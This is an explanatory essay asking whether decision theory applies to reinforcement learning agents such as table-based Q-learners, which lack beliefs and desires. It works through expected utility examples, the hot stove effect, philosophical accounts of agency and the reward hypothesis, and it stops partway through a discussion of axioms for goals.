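# Does decision theory apply to reinforcement learning agents that lack beliefs and desires?

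## What decision theory asks of an agent, and what a reinforcement learning agent is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The usual answer is that a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers mostly teach this as a theory about minds, in which probabilities measure how strongly someone believes something and utilities measure how much she wants it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the subject is as much a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice, and an "agent" is something, usually a person, that can deliberate.

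Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies systems that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the field's basic aim, to find the way of behaving with the highest expected total reward, as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. Yet one common design is just a table of numbers, one for each action in each situation, and a rule for adjusting them slightly after each try. Nothing in such a table looks like a belief that it is raining or a wish to stay dry. Either decision theory can apply without beliefs and desires, or engineers mean something weaker by the principle than philosophers do.

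### Expected utility and the attitudes behind it

A decision problem starts with a set of options and a set of states, where a state is a way the world might be that affects how the options turn out. Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of taking option a when the state is s. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) U(a, s)

where Σ means "add up over all the states". An example from the course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows the arithmetic. You find a mushroom, and you are fairly confident that it is an edible paddy straw, but it could be a poisonous death cap.

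| | Paddy straw (probability 0.8) | Death cap (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied (+1) | dead (−100) |
| Don't eat | hungry (−1) | hungry (−1) |

Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Not eating has 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1. Not eating is therefore the better option, even though eating would most likely turn out fine. With these utilities, you would have to be more than 98% sure that the mushroom was a paddy straw before eating became the better option. The −19.2 is an average used only to rank the options. Nobody experiences it, since eating leaves you either satisfied or dead. Because only the ranking matters, the scale is arbitrary, and multiplying every utility by ten or adding five to each would leave the ranking unchanged.

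The formula in this simple form uses the same probabilities whichever option the agent takes, so it only works where the choice leaves the state alone. Suppose a learner driver reasons that if she is going to pass her test, she would rather not have paid for a lesson, and that if she is going to fail, she would also rather not have paid. She concludes that she should skip the lesson, which overlooks that the lesson could help her pass. Where actions influence what happens next, as they do all the time in reinforcement learning, the probabilities have to be probabilities of a result given an action. (What to do when an action is only a *sign* of a state, and not a cause of it, is a famous dispute, and Newcomb's problem, which comes up in a later section, is its standard example.)

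Philosophers usually take P and U to describe propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that could be true or false. For example, you can believe that the mushroom is safe, hope that it is, or fear that it isn't. Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so it ought to change if the two disagree. When a desire doesn't match the world, the agent tries to change the world. A credence is a belief with a strength attached, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Utility stands for desire in a broad sense that covers everything that motivates the agent, from hunger to moral principle.

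*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* holds that decision theory requires only a fairly simple mind. Many animals without language have an inner representation of their surroundings that a credence function can usefully model, and on this account that is enough. Other philosophers think that belief requires language, and their argument comes up later, along with the rats.

To prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing, but decision theorists disagree about what a preference is. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat it as a judgement that explains why someone chooses as she does. Many economists treat it as only a disposition to choose. The difference matters for the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Someone might well have no judgement about whether it is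 better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If preference is only a disposition to choose, however, she satisfies completeness automatically, because she will end up doing something. On this view, any machine that has to output some action at every step satisfies it too.

A representation theorem proves that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem takes the probabilities as known and derives the utilities from the agent's preferences, while Savage's 1954 theorem derives both from preferences alone. The theorems establish only that the agent chooses *as though* it were calculating expected utility. The section on reading beliefs and goals into a policy discusses whether anything inside the agent corresponds to these probabilities and utilities.

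The philosopher Bradley (2017), in *Rational Belief and Desire*, comes at the subject from the other end and asks what an agent must be able to do if it is to make decisions at all:

- represent possible features of its environment and tell them apart;
- perceive or infer which of these features are actually present;
- compare them by some standard of value;
- work out what options it has, evaluate them, and carry one out.

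This list looks demanding, but Bradley points out that the judgements need not be refined, detailed or even conscious. He applies the list to a thermostat and concludes that it fits only in part. The thermostat represents the temperature and registers which temperature is the actual one. It has crude values (cold is bad, warm is good) and three options, which are to switch the heating on, switch it off, or do nothing. But it makes no judgement about what would happen if it took one option or another. We can say that the heating came on because the room was cold and heating would warm it, but the fact that heating would warm the room played no part in causing the switch to close.

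That objection mostly concerns the word "evaluate" in the last capacity. The thermostat's designer, rather than the thermostat, evaluated its options by their consequences. Learning systems fall somewhere in between. No engineer tells a trial-and-error learner which action to take in which situation. The system develops its own scores for its options from what happened when it tried them. It is much less clear whether having a score derived from past consequences amounts to judging what the consequences would be, and Bradley's list doesn't settle the question.

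### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position on a chessboard or a robot's location. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and sends back a reward, which is a single number. A model of the environment consists of the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and the reward for each action in each state. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process, which is the standard mathematical setting. The agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter in an AI textbook, describes this as "decision-theoretic planning" for cases where nobody has specified the models.

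In artificial systems, it is clear where the reward comes from. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide to the field for philosophers of mind, describes it as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve. The source of reward is much less clear in animals and people. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats it as an open question what the reward function corresponds to in us, if anything.

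What the agent's training tries to make large is the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to hurry. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. One can read γ as impatience, or as the chance that the interaction will go on for another step. Setting γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends.

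A policy is a rule that maps the agent's situation, or its whole history, to an action or to a probability for each action. An agent has a policy if it does something in every situation it could get into, even if the rule isn't written down anywhere inside it.

The last basic notion is the action value, usually written Q(s, a), which is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An action can have a high value without being rewarding itself. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, so an agent that considered only immediate reward would never grind them. Grinding still has a high value because it is a step towards the coffee.

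Take a delivery robot at a junction in a corridor. Reaching the docking station brings a reward of 10. The short way gets the robot there in one step, but the floor is bad, and 15% of the time the robot gets stuck and the run ends with a reward of 0. The long way is safe, and the 10 arrives on the third step. With γ = 0.9 the action values are:

Q(junction, short) = 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5

Q(junction, long) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

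The robot should go the short way. If it discounted future rewards less, with γ = 0.99, it should go the long way, which would then be worth about 9.8. The first line has the same form as the mushroom calculation, multiplying probabilities by quantities that measure how good each result is. The section on reward discusses whether those quantities count as utilities.

There are two broad ways to build a robot that chooses the right corridor. A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and uses the predictions to choose. It has a world model, which gives, at least roughly, the probability of each next state after each action. A model-based robot would store the probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 and the rewards 10 and 0, and would do the multiplication when it reached the junction. Haas compares this to a chess player who looks a few moves ahead along each branch and picks the best line.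 A model-free agent has no component that predicts the results of its actions. It learns the value of each corridor directly, by going down each one many times and keeping something like a running average of the rewards, so it ends up storing the values 8.5 and 8.1.

Some model-free agents are trained with what Murphy calls policy-based methods, which adjust the policy itself, making actions more likely when a good return follows them. The finished agent may contain no estimate of value at all. Many systems also replace the table with a neural network, since no table could have a row for every position in Go. The term "model-free" can then mislead, because it describes only how engineers built the agent, and a large network could in principle come to contain a world model that nobody designed. Model-based agents need a lot of computation to learn, maintain and use their models, while model-free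 agents may need a huge number of tries to find a good policy.

So far the agent has been able to see what state it is in, but often it can't. Murphy's example is a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many different places. One remedy is to have the agent keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and revise it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to being in corridor A or corridor B, and its camera then detects a door. If the camera would detect one 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, the probability of A rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. This is how a credence is supposed to behave. But "belief state" is an engineer's label, which doesn't show that the robot believes anything. Murphy himself uses quotation marks when he says that the agent does this updating "in its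 head".

The field uses many such words. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's "goal", and a model represents the agent's "understanding" of its environment. "Agent" is used just as loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to imply deliberation, while Murphy applies it to anything with an internal state and a policy. According to the write-up in Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), David Abel of Google DeepMind opened a talk in 2026 by saying that "agency" is now where "computation" was before Turing, a word that everybody uses without a precise definition. Both disciplines speak of agents that maximise expected utility, but the shared wording is not much evidence that they are talking about the same thing.

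### Three senses in which decision theory may apply

Asking what "apply" means clears up some of the confusion. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) opens by classifying conceptions of rationality, each of which suggests a different way for decision theory to be true of an agent.

The traditional conception of rationality is mentalistic. It holds that only a creature with a faculty of reason can be rational or irrational, and that having this faculty means having certain inner states, including beliefs and desires. The norms of rationality apply to those states. Some philosophers in this tradition think the states must respond to the right reasons, while others think they need only fit together, so that someone who has decided to go to Paris is under some pressure to work out how to get there. Decision theory suits the second group best, since its formula relates attitudes to one another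 and puts few constraints on what they are about. On the mentalistic reading of decision theory, its probabilities and utilities stand for real states inside the agent, so the theory is not true of an agent that lacks them, however well it behaves.

Behaviouristic approaches apply the demand for coherence to an agent's choices instead of its mental states. If the preferences revealed by those choices obey the axioms of some representation theorem, then there are probabilities and utilities that fit the choices. On the behaviouristic reading, to have these probabilities and utilities is just to choose in a coherent pattern that they summarise. As Icard notes, treating the agent as a black box lets the theory cover animals whose inner workings may be quite unlike ours. But the choices must still be coherent. An agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A fits no utility function over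 those options, whatever its inner workings.

Icard calls the third conception thin and builds his own work on it. An agent is rational in this sense to the extent that its actions bring about what is good for it. The probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's own. A biologist can use reproductive fitness as the utility, an experimenter can set the payoffs in a laboratory task, and an engineer can choose a measure of success at the job. One of Icard's examples is a mail-sorting machine that runs neural networks to read handwritten postcodes. More accurate networks may take longer, and if the machine takes too long, the next parcel arrives and jams it. Given the utilities and the arrival times, there is a best sequence of networks to run, and we can work it out without asking whether the machine has any preference about jams.

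On the thin reading, decision theory obviously applies to reinforcement learning agents. The engineer supplies the reward, the environment determines the probabilities, and a policy scores well or badly. But by the same standard it applies to a thermostat, and Icard extends it to a system of valves and pumps for managing stormwater. One might object that a theory that applies to such systems can't tell us anything about agency. I think the objection is half right, but a thin verdict can still be false, and it can be useful to the engineer.

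The robot that goes the long way at γ = 0.9 is doing worse than it could, but this verdict doesn't explain why it takes that route. Icard concedes that "rational" may sound like an abuse of language here, and that thin verdicts depend on how the theorist describes the agent's predicament. If the theorist specifies a different reward, the same behaviour can go from excellent to terrible even though the machine hasn't changed.

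The answer is less certain on the behaviouristic reading, because a learner often takes random actions during training to find out what they do, and its choices may not be consistent from one day to the next. On the mentalistic reading, the answer depends entirely on what is inside the agent, which is where the cases differ most.

### The questions for each case

The same questions apply to each case in the following sections: what plays the part of probability, what plays the part of utility, whether these two can be changed separately, and what counts as an option.

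The question about options is easy to overlook because in most reinforcement learning problems an engineer has listed the actions in advance. But Murphy states the principle of maximum expected utility in terms of choosing a *policy*, and in a trained system the learning algorithm searched among policies. The robot at the junction picks only a corridor, not a policy for picking corridors. A system can therefore be produced by something that maximises expected utility without being a maximiser itself, so it matters whether a claim is about the system or about what produced it.

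It matters that beliefs and desires can change separately because they have different directions of fit. If an expert looks at the mushroom and your credence that it is a paddy straw rises to 0.99, the expected utility of eating it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is better than the −1 for not eating, so you should eat. If you instead learn that you have an antidote in your bag, so that a death cap would mean a bad evening (−5) rather than death, the expected utility of eating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, and you should also eat. The expert changed only your credence about the mushroom, while the antidote changed only how bad one of the results would be. Someone who has both attitudes can take in either piece of news and act on it at once.

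The model-free robot's 8.5 could have come from an 85% chance of a reward of 10 or equally from a 50% chance of 17. The robot stores only the product, so there seems to be no fact about which part of the 8.5 is a belief about the floor and which part is a desire to reach the dock. Suppose the engineer decides that a stuck robot is a hazard and sets the reward for getting stuck at −10. The short way is now worth 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−10) = 7, less than the 8.1 for the long way. A model-based robot that receives the new reward can redo the calculation and take the long way on its next run. The model-free robot can't, so it will keep taking the short way until it has got stuck often enough to bring the 8.5 below 8.1. Icard makes the general point that a strategy learned without a model may be next to useless if what is good for the agent changes dramatically while the transition probabilities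 stay the same.

Passing this test is not enough to show that a system has beliefs and desires, since a spreadsheet with one column for probabilities and another for payoffs would pass. Failing is more informative, at least against the mentalistic reading, because it is hard to see what could make one part of a single stored number a belief and another part a desire. The test is also practical. An experimenter can change the reward, hold the environment's dynamics fixed, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes before any further training.

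## A learner that stores only a table of action values

Q-learning is the simplest case to consider. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes it as a way for an agent to learn to act well from the consequences of its actions, without building a map of its surroundings. The learner looks up the row for its current state in its table of action values and usually takes the action with the highest value.

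### The update rule and when it works

Suppose the learner is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes a single entry in the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The arrow means "replace the number on the left with the result on the right". The term max Q(s′, b) is the highest number in the new state's row, across all the actions b available there, and γ is the discount factor. So r + γ max Q(s′, b) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward just received plus the learner's discounted stored estimate of what is still to come. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, which engineers call the temporal difference error. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the learner closes. At α = 0.1, the old number moves a tenth of the way towards the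 new estimate.

Credit for a late reward moves back through the table one step at a time. The delivery robot's long route, for example, gives a reward of 10 on the third step. If the table starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first run changes only the entry for the last step, from 0 to 1. On the second run, the entry for the middle step rises to 0.09, because that step now leads to a state with a 1 in its row. The entry at the junction stays at 0 until the third run, when it rises to 0.0081, and it has to reach 8.1.

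Watkins and Dayan proved that it gets there. With probability 1, the whole table converges to the true optimal values if four conditions hold:

- the environment is a finite Markov decision process, and no reward exceeds some fixed size;
- the learner uses a look-up table, with a separate entry for each action in each state;
- it tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

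The condition on the learning rates makes them shrink slowly enough that the entry can reach the right value, but fast enough that random variation in the rewards doesn't keep changing it forever. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not, because its squares add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan concede that the requirement to try everything infinitely often may seem strong, but they point out that no method could guarantee finding the best policy in a random environment with less.

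Their proof also bears on what the numbers in the table mean. The learner's experience can be written as a stack of cards that defines a game. Each card records one step's state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest step on top and the table's starting values on the bottom card. To take action a in state s, you search down from the top for a card with that state and action, then toss a coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, you collect the card's reward, move to its next state and continue with the cards underneath. On tails, you look further down for another match. If you reach the bottom card, you collect the starting value for that state and action, and the game ends.

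The numbers in the learner's table are exactly the optimal values for this game, and the game comes to match the real environment as the stack grows. So at every stage of learning, the table gives the correct expected returns for some set of probabilities and rewards. But those probabilities and rewards belong to a game that Watkins and Dayan invented for a proof. The learner adjusts one number in its table after each step and stores no cards or any other record of the step.

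### Two levers

In this example, the learner chooses between two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 4. The risky lever gives 10 or 0 with equal chance, so it is better on average, with an expected reward of 5. Each pull ends the episode, so the update rule simplifies to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). The learning rate α is 0.1, and the table starts with the correct values, 4 for the safe lever and 5 for the risky one.

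The learner pulls the risky lever and gets three zeros in a row, which happens one time in eight. The stored value goes

5 → 4.5 → 4.05 → 3.645

If the learner always takes the action with the higher value in its table, it now switches to the safe lever. That lever gives a reward of 4, which matches its entry, so the entry stays at 4. The entry for the risky lever stays at 3.645, because only pulling that lever can change it. The learner therefore never pulls the risky lever again, even though it would receive 1 more per pull on average.

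A few early wins would only postpone this. Even if the stored value were nearly 10, nine zeros in a row would bring it below 4, and a learner that keeps pulling the lever will eventually get nine zeros in a row. So a learner that never takes a lower-ranked action ends up on the worse lever with probability 1. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because the learner has stopped trying one of its actions.

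The usual remedy is exploration, or sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best. An ε-greedy learner picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the top-ranked action. Icard describes some less crude rules. Softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen, with better chances for higher values. Another rule adds a bonus to actions the learner has rarely tried, which shrinks with each try. Any of these rules will eventually bring the learner back to the risky lever, where a single win raises its entry from 3.645 to about 4.28 and makes it the top-ranked action again.

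Exploration helps, but with ε = 0.1 the learner still ranks the risky lever second roughly 80% of the time, even though that lever is better. The learner pulls the lower-ranked lever in only 5% of rounds, because half of its random picks land on the higher-ranked one. The risky lever's stored value is below 4 after only about one in five pulls of that lever, but it then stays there for about 20 rounds before the next pull revises it. A value above 4 lasts about one round. The learner keeps misranking the levers this often as long as the learning rate stays at 0.1. If the rate falls as the theorem requires and exploration continues, the stored value settles at 5 and the learner ranks the levers correctly.

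### Risk aversion that nobody designed

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a story, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one. The learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates, and the rewards bring the estimate down, but it avoids an option it underestimates and so collects no evidence that could raise the estimate. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that sample an unpromising option less often but don't give it up.

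Denrell and March show that learning from success can by itself produce this kind of caution, which people usually attribute to character or organisational culture, and that it works against new options as well as risky ones. Slower learning weakens the effect. At a learning rate of 0.05, the learner would abandon the risky lever after five zeros rather than three. But if the lever broke and always returned zero, the slower learner would also take five pulls to leave it. Denrell and March make the general point that protection against giving up too early also makes a learner persist with bad options.

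The effect is quite general for ε-greedy learners. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), Haupt and Narayanan studied one that stores the plain average of each action's past rewards and explores less and less over time. They proved that if it chooses between a fixed payoff and a symmetric random payoff with the same average, such as 0 against an even chance of 1 or −1, its probability of choosing the fixed payoff approaches 1. Both stored averages still converge to the true value, but the random option's average is slightly too low most of the time. When the risky option is strictly better, as in the lever example, the bias is only temporary for this kind of learner.

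That algorithm has no explicit rule about risk. It averages the rewards from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest average, which is as close to risk-neutral as an instruction can get. Haupt and Narayanan also found two ways to remove the bias without changing the rewards. One gives extra weight to rewards from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

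This is awkward for the behaviouristic reading. Suppose an economist knows the payoffs and watches the learner pull the safe lever most of the time. A utility function with diminishing returns would fit these choices. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for example, the safe lever is worth 2 and the risky one only about 1.58. A utility equal to the payoff would fit just as well, combined with a mistaken belief that the risky lever wins less than 40% of the time. A behaviourist can say that either description summarises the choices and that this is all a utility function is for. But an economist who relied on the square root would expect the learner to keep favouring the safe lever after an engineer added the bonus for untried actions, when in fact the bonus removes that preference.

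The learner's apparent timidity is not always a mistake. Denrell proves in *Adaptive learning and risk taking* that a risk-neutral decision maker can learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, even when it follows the best possible policy for learning. Trying the gamble to learn more about it can mean giving up reward, so at some point the learner does better to stop. The bias can also favour the gamble, for example if it usually returns slightly more than the sure thing but very occasionally brings a large loss. Learners with the same objective can therefore look timid or reckless, depending on how the payoffs are distributed.

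### One number for probability and utility

Now suppose the risky lever's prize becomes worthless overnight, so that a win brings a reward of 0. Like the robot's 8.5 for the short corridor, the stored 5 won't change until the learner tries the action again. Three more pulls will then take it to 4.5, 4.05 and 3.645, just as three unlucky pulls did before. The same would happen if someone had jammed the lever so that it could never win.

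Bad luck, a jammed lever and a worthless prize call for different responses. After bad luck, you should carry on. If the lever is jammed, you should look for another lever with the same prize. If the prize is worthless, you should avoid every lever that offers it. An agent with separate beliefs and desires could draw these distinctions. The table after three pulls is the same in all three cases, so nothing in it could tell the learner which has happened. If a third lever offered the same worthless prize, the learner would have to find that out separately, by pulling it. (Psychologists test rats in a similar way, by spoiling a food that the animals have learned to work for, which a later section describes.)

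The delay is greater in the long corridor. If the dock stops giving reward, the drop in value has to spread back through the table as the original reward did, so the entry at the junction doesn't start to fall until the third run.

The table's columns are the agent's options, but the table doesn't store probabilities and utilities separately. As with the robot's 8.5, many different pairs would fit the same entry. A 36.45% chance of 10 gives 3.645, for example. So does the card game from the convergence proof, with a 27.1% chance of 0 and a 72.9% chance of 5, although the real lever never gives a reward of 5. Someone who already knows the rewards can sometimes work back from stored values to the probabilities, and a later section discusses world models that researchers recovered from model-free agents in a similar way.

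*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes R-Max, an algorithm that searches forward with a model. R-Max also uses look-up tables, but instead of action values, one table stores the state to expect after each action and another stores the reward to expect in each state. To choose, R-Max works through every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the expected rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Once its reward table lists the prize as worthless, every lever that leads to the prize loses its value at the next calculation. With ten actions and six steps of look-ahead, that calculation covers a million sequences.

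There is no sharp line between the two designs. Watkins and Dayan point out that a Q-learner could remember its experiences and learn from each of them repeatedly. If it did this without limit, it would arrive at the same values as an agent that built a model from those experiences and calculated the best actions for that model. An engineer could then change each 10 in the remembered record to 0 and have the learner go through it again, which would change the table without any new pulls. The probabilities and rewards would be separable in the memory, though still not in the table. Icard cites research suggesting that brains may do something similar, with a habit system learning from experience simulated by an internal model.

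### Minimal agency and action for reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a table learner is an agent. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour under the control of thought, and illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. For Dretske, the visual state now amounts to a belief that there are red pellets ahead, because its connection with pellets helps to explain why it came to cause pecking.

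The way a Q-learner registers its state would pass this test too. Butlin thinks the test is too easy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas using internal states that correlate with pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. During training it received the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin therefore adds the condition that an agent's learning must be sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs, and must serve to improve some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning meets this condition through the term γ max Q(s′, b). The robot learns to enter the long corridor, which gives no reward at first, because of what the corridor leads to.

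Pulling either of the two levers doesn't change the state, so it can't influence later inputs, and Butlin says that systems for solving problems of this type are not generally agents. The account therefore has the odd consequence that the same update rule produces an agent in the corridor but not at the levers. That is defensible if agency means making use of one's effects on the world over time. But Butlin's criterion for agency can't also determine where decision theory applies, because choosing between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 is an ordinary decision problem.

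Butlin also holds that agency depends on a system's history. An engineer could train a system to copy a Q-learner's choice in every state by using supervised learning, which gives the system the correct answer for each input. Butlin would not count the copy as an agent, but would still count the original as one even with its learning switched off. Neither the behaviouristic nor the thin reading allows this distinction, because the two systems make the same choices and do equally well.

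The LessWrong post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* challenges the contrast with supervised learning. It asks why reward training should be more likely than other training to produce internal planning in a given network, and argues that the field adopted the word "agent" for unrelated reasons. This is a good objection to anyone who infers planning from the training method. A Q-table does no planning, but Butlin's condition doesn't require any, so the objection is weaker against Butlin's view.

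Planning matters for a more demanding kind of agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forward with a model are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. The argument, as given in Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is that such a system represents facts that count in favour of its action, given its goals, and acts on them. R-Max, for example, represents the fact that the risky lever leads to the prize half the time. The Q-learner pulls the lever because this was true in the past, but it does not represent the fact.

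Dung grants that a Q-learner has goals in a minimal sense, because attributing goals to it can help predict what it does. But he objects that forward search by itself is only a more sophisticated form of control. If it were enough for acting on reasons, unconscious calculations in the brain's motor system might count too. Dung thinks the reasons must belong to the system, as beliefs do. He adopts an account on which a belief carries information separately from any motivation and can combine with different motivations. The Q-table doesn't fit this account, because each entry contains both information and motivation. R-Max goes surprisingly far towards fitting it, because its table of next states would work with any table of rewards and changes with new evidence.

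Dung then adds the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether less would be enough. Decision theory doesn't seem to need this ability, because the expected utility formula has no term for whether an agent approves of its reasons. Reflection may well matter, though, for intentional action in the full human sense.

Others draw the boundary of agency elsewhere. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the ability to model what one's actions would bring about essential to agency, which excludes the Q-learner. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. People who hold these different views can agree about what a Q-table contains. They differ over which of its properties justify the word "agent", and settling that wouldn't add a probability or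 a utility to the table.

### Fast, automatic intentions

One might reply that people, too, often act intentionally without calculating much. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road does so intentionally, though she has no time to compare outcomes. Ashton and Franklin (2025) develop this idea in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They liken model-free agents to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic, and model-based agents to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They argue that a system can show a kind of intentionality without planning.

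Ashton and Franklin test the idea against a definition of intent from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Roughly, you intend a result if you want it, believe that your action might bring it about, and act for that reason. They have doubts about the belief condition, because a Q-learner at the levers stores a number for pulling a lever but nothing about what pulling it leads to. To get around this, they judge the agent's intent together with the environment that trained it. If pulling the lever led to the prize during training, and the value of pulling rose as a result, then the prize explains why the agent pulls it.

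The connection between action and result explains the pull only as a thermostat's designer explains why the heating comes on. It shaped the table during training, but the finished table doesn't contain it. The analogy with the driver fails for the same reason. She has many beliefs about cars and children, and although she didn't consult them in that half-second, she can say afterwards why she braked. She might not have braked if she had known that the "child" was a cardboard cut-out. A Q-learner has only the fast reactions, without any such beliefs. The comparison with System 1 shows that an action can be intentional without deliberation at the time, but not without any belief about its result.

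### Whether the numbers represent anything

A learner without beliefs might still represent something, though enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's active interaction with its surroundings, are often sceptical. The more radical enactivists hold that basic skills need no inner representations, and they would regard a Q-table as a set of adjustable tendencies to act. They could still accept that the learner has goals. Dung notes that enactivists attribute minimal goals even to bacteria.

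In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada takes the opposite view, treating action values as representations that predict future reward. The two levers give this view some support. The entry of 3.645 is wrong, because the risky lever is worth 5, and the update rule treats the entry as something that can be wrong, since it measures the gap between the entry and the reward received. The entry's exact size matters too. If the safe lever's entry is 4, entries of 5 and 9 for the risky lever produce the same choice today, but the learner would give up the risky lever after three zeros if it started at 5 and after eight if it started at 9. A ranking of the levers would leave out that difference.

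An enactivist can answer that the gap is just another step in the mechanism, and that the number is an estimate only in a theorist's description. This answer is more convincing for learners that adjust a policy directly. Their numbers may set only how likely each action is, so they can improve without storing anything true or false about the levers. For Q-learning, the representational reading explains more, because the convergence theorem gives the values the numbers are supposed to match and the conditions under which they will match them.

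The entries still match only the total reward to expect, and include nothing about the prize, the odds or the state that follows. At most, the learner has something like a belief that pulling this lever is worth 3.645. On that reading, desire would have to come from the reward, which reaches the learner from outside and has no entry in the table.

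## The proposal that reward is the agent's utility

Researchers in reinforcement learning often take the reward to define an agent's goal. As Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the hypothesis in 2004: everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this is true, an engineer can express any goal as a reward function, and total reward plays the role that utility plays in decision theory.

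The hypothesis doesn't specify whose goals these are. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish two cases in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Goals are subjective if the agent has the preferences and can work out the reward from what it observes. They are objective if a designer has the preferences and sends the agent numbers that reflect them, perhaps using information that the agent lacks. The delivery robot's goals are objective in this sense, because the engineer wants it to reach the dock and the robot receives a 10 for doing so.

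According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay, Sutton thinks that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of the system as having one. This is close to the behaviouristic reading, and it doesn't require anything inside the agent to correspond to the goal.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They ask which of these orderings a reward function can reproduce if the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

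They prove that the ordering must satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Pursuing justice and mercy with no view about how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
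| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average energy use |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accepting any risk of a crash, however small, to save time |

An energy limit can break independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as it can while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 9 but uses 14, which is over the limit, so A is better. If a coin toss decides between each plan and a plan C that earns nothing and uses 4 units, the mixture with A earns 2.5 on average and uses 7 units, while the mixture with B earns 4.5 and uses 9. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better.

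If a goal satisfies these four axioms, there is a utility function over whole histories. One could then define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far. This makes the reward hypothesis almost trivially true, but the reward may depend on the whole history, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past.

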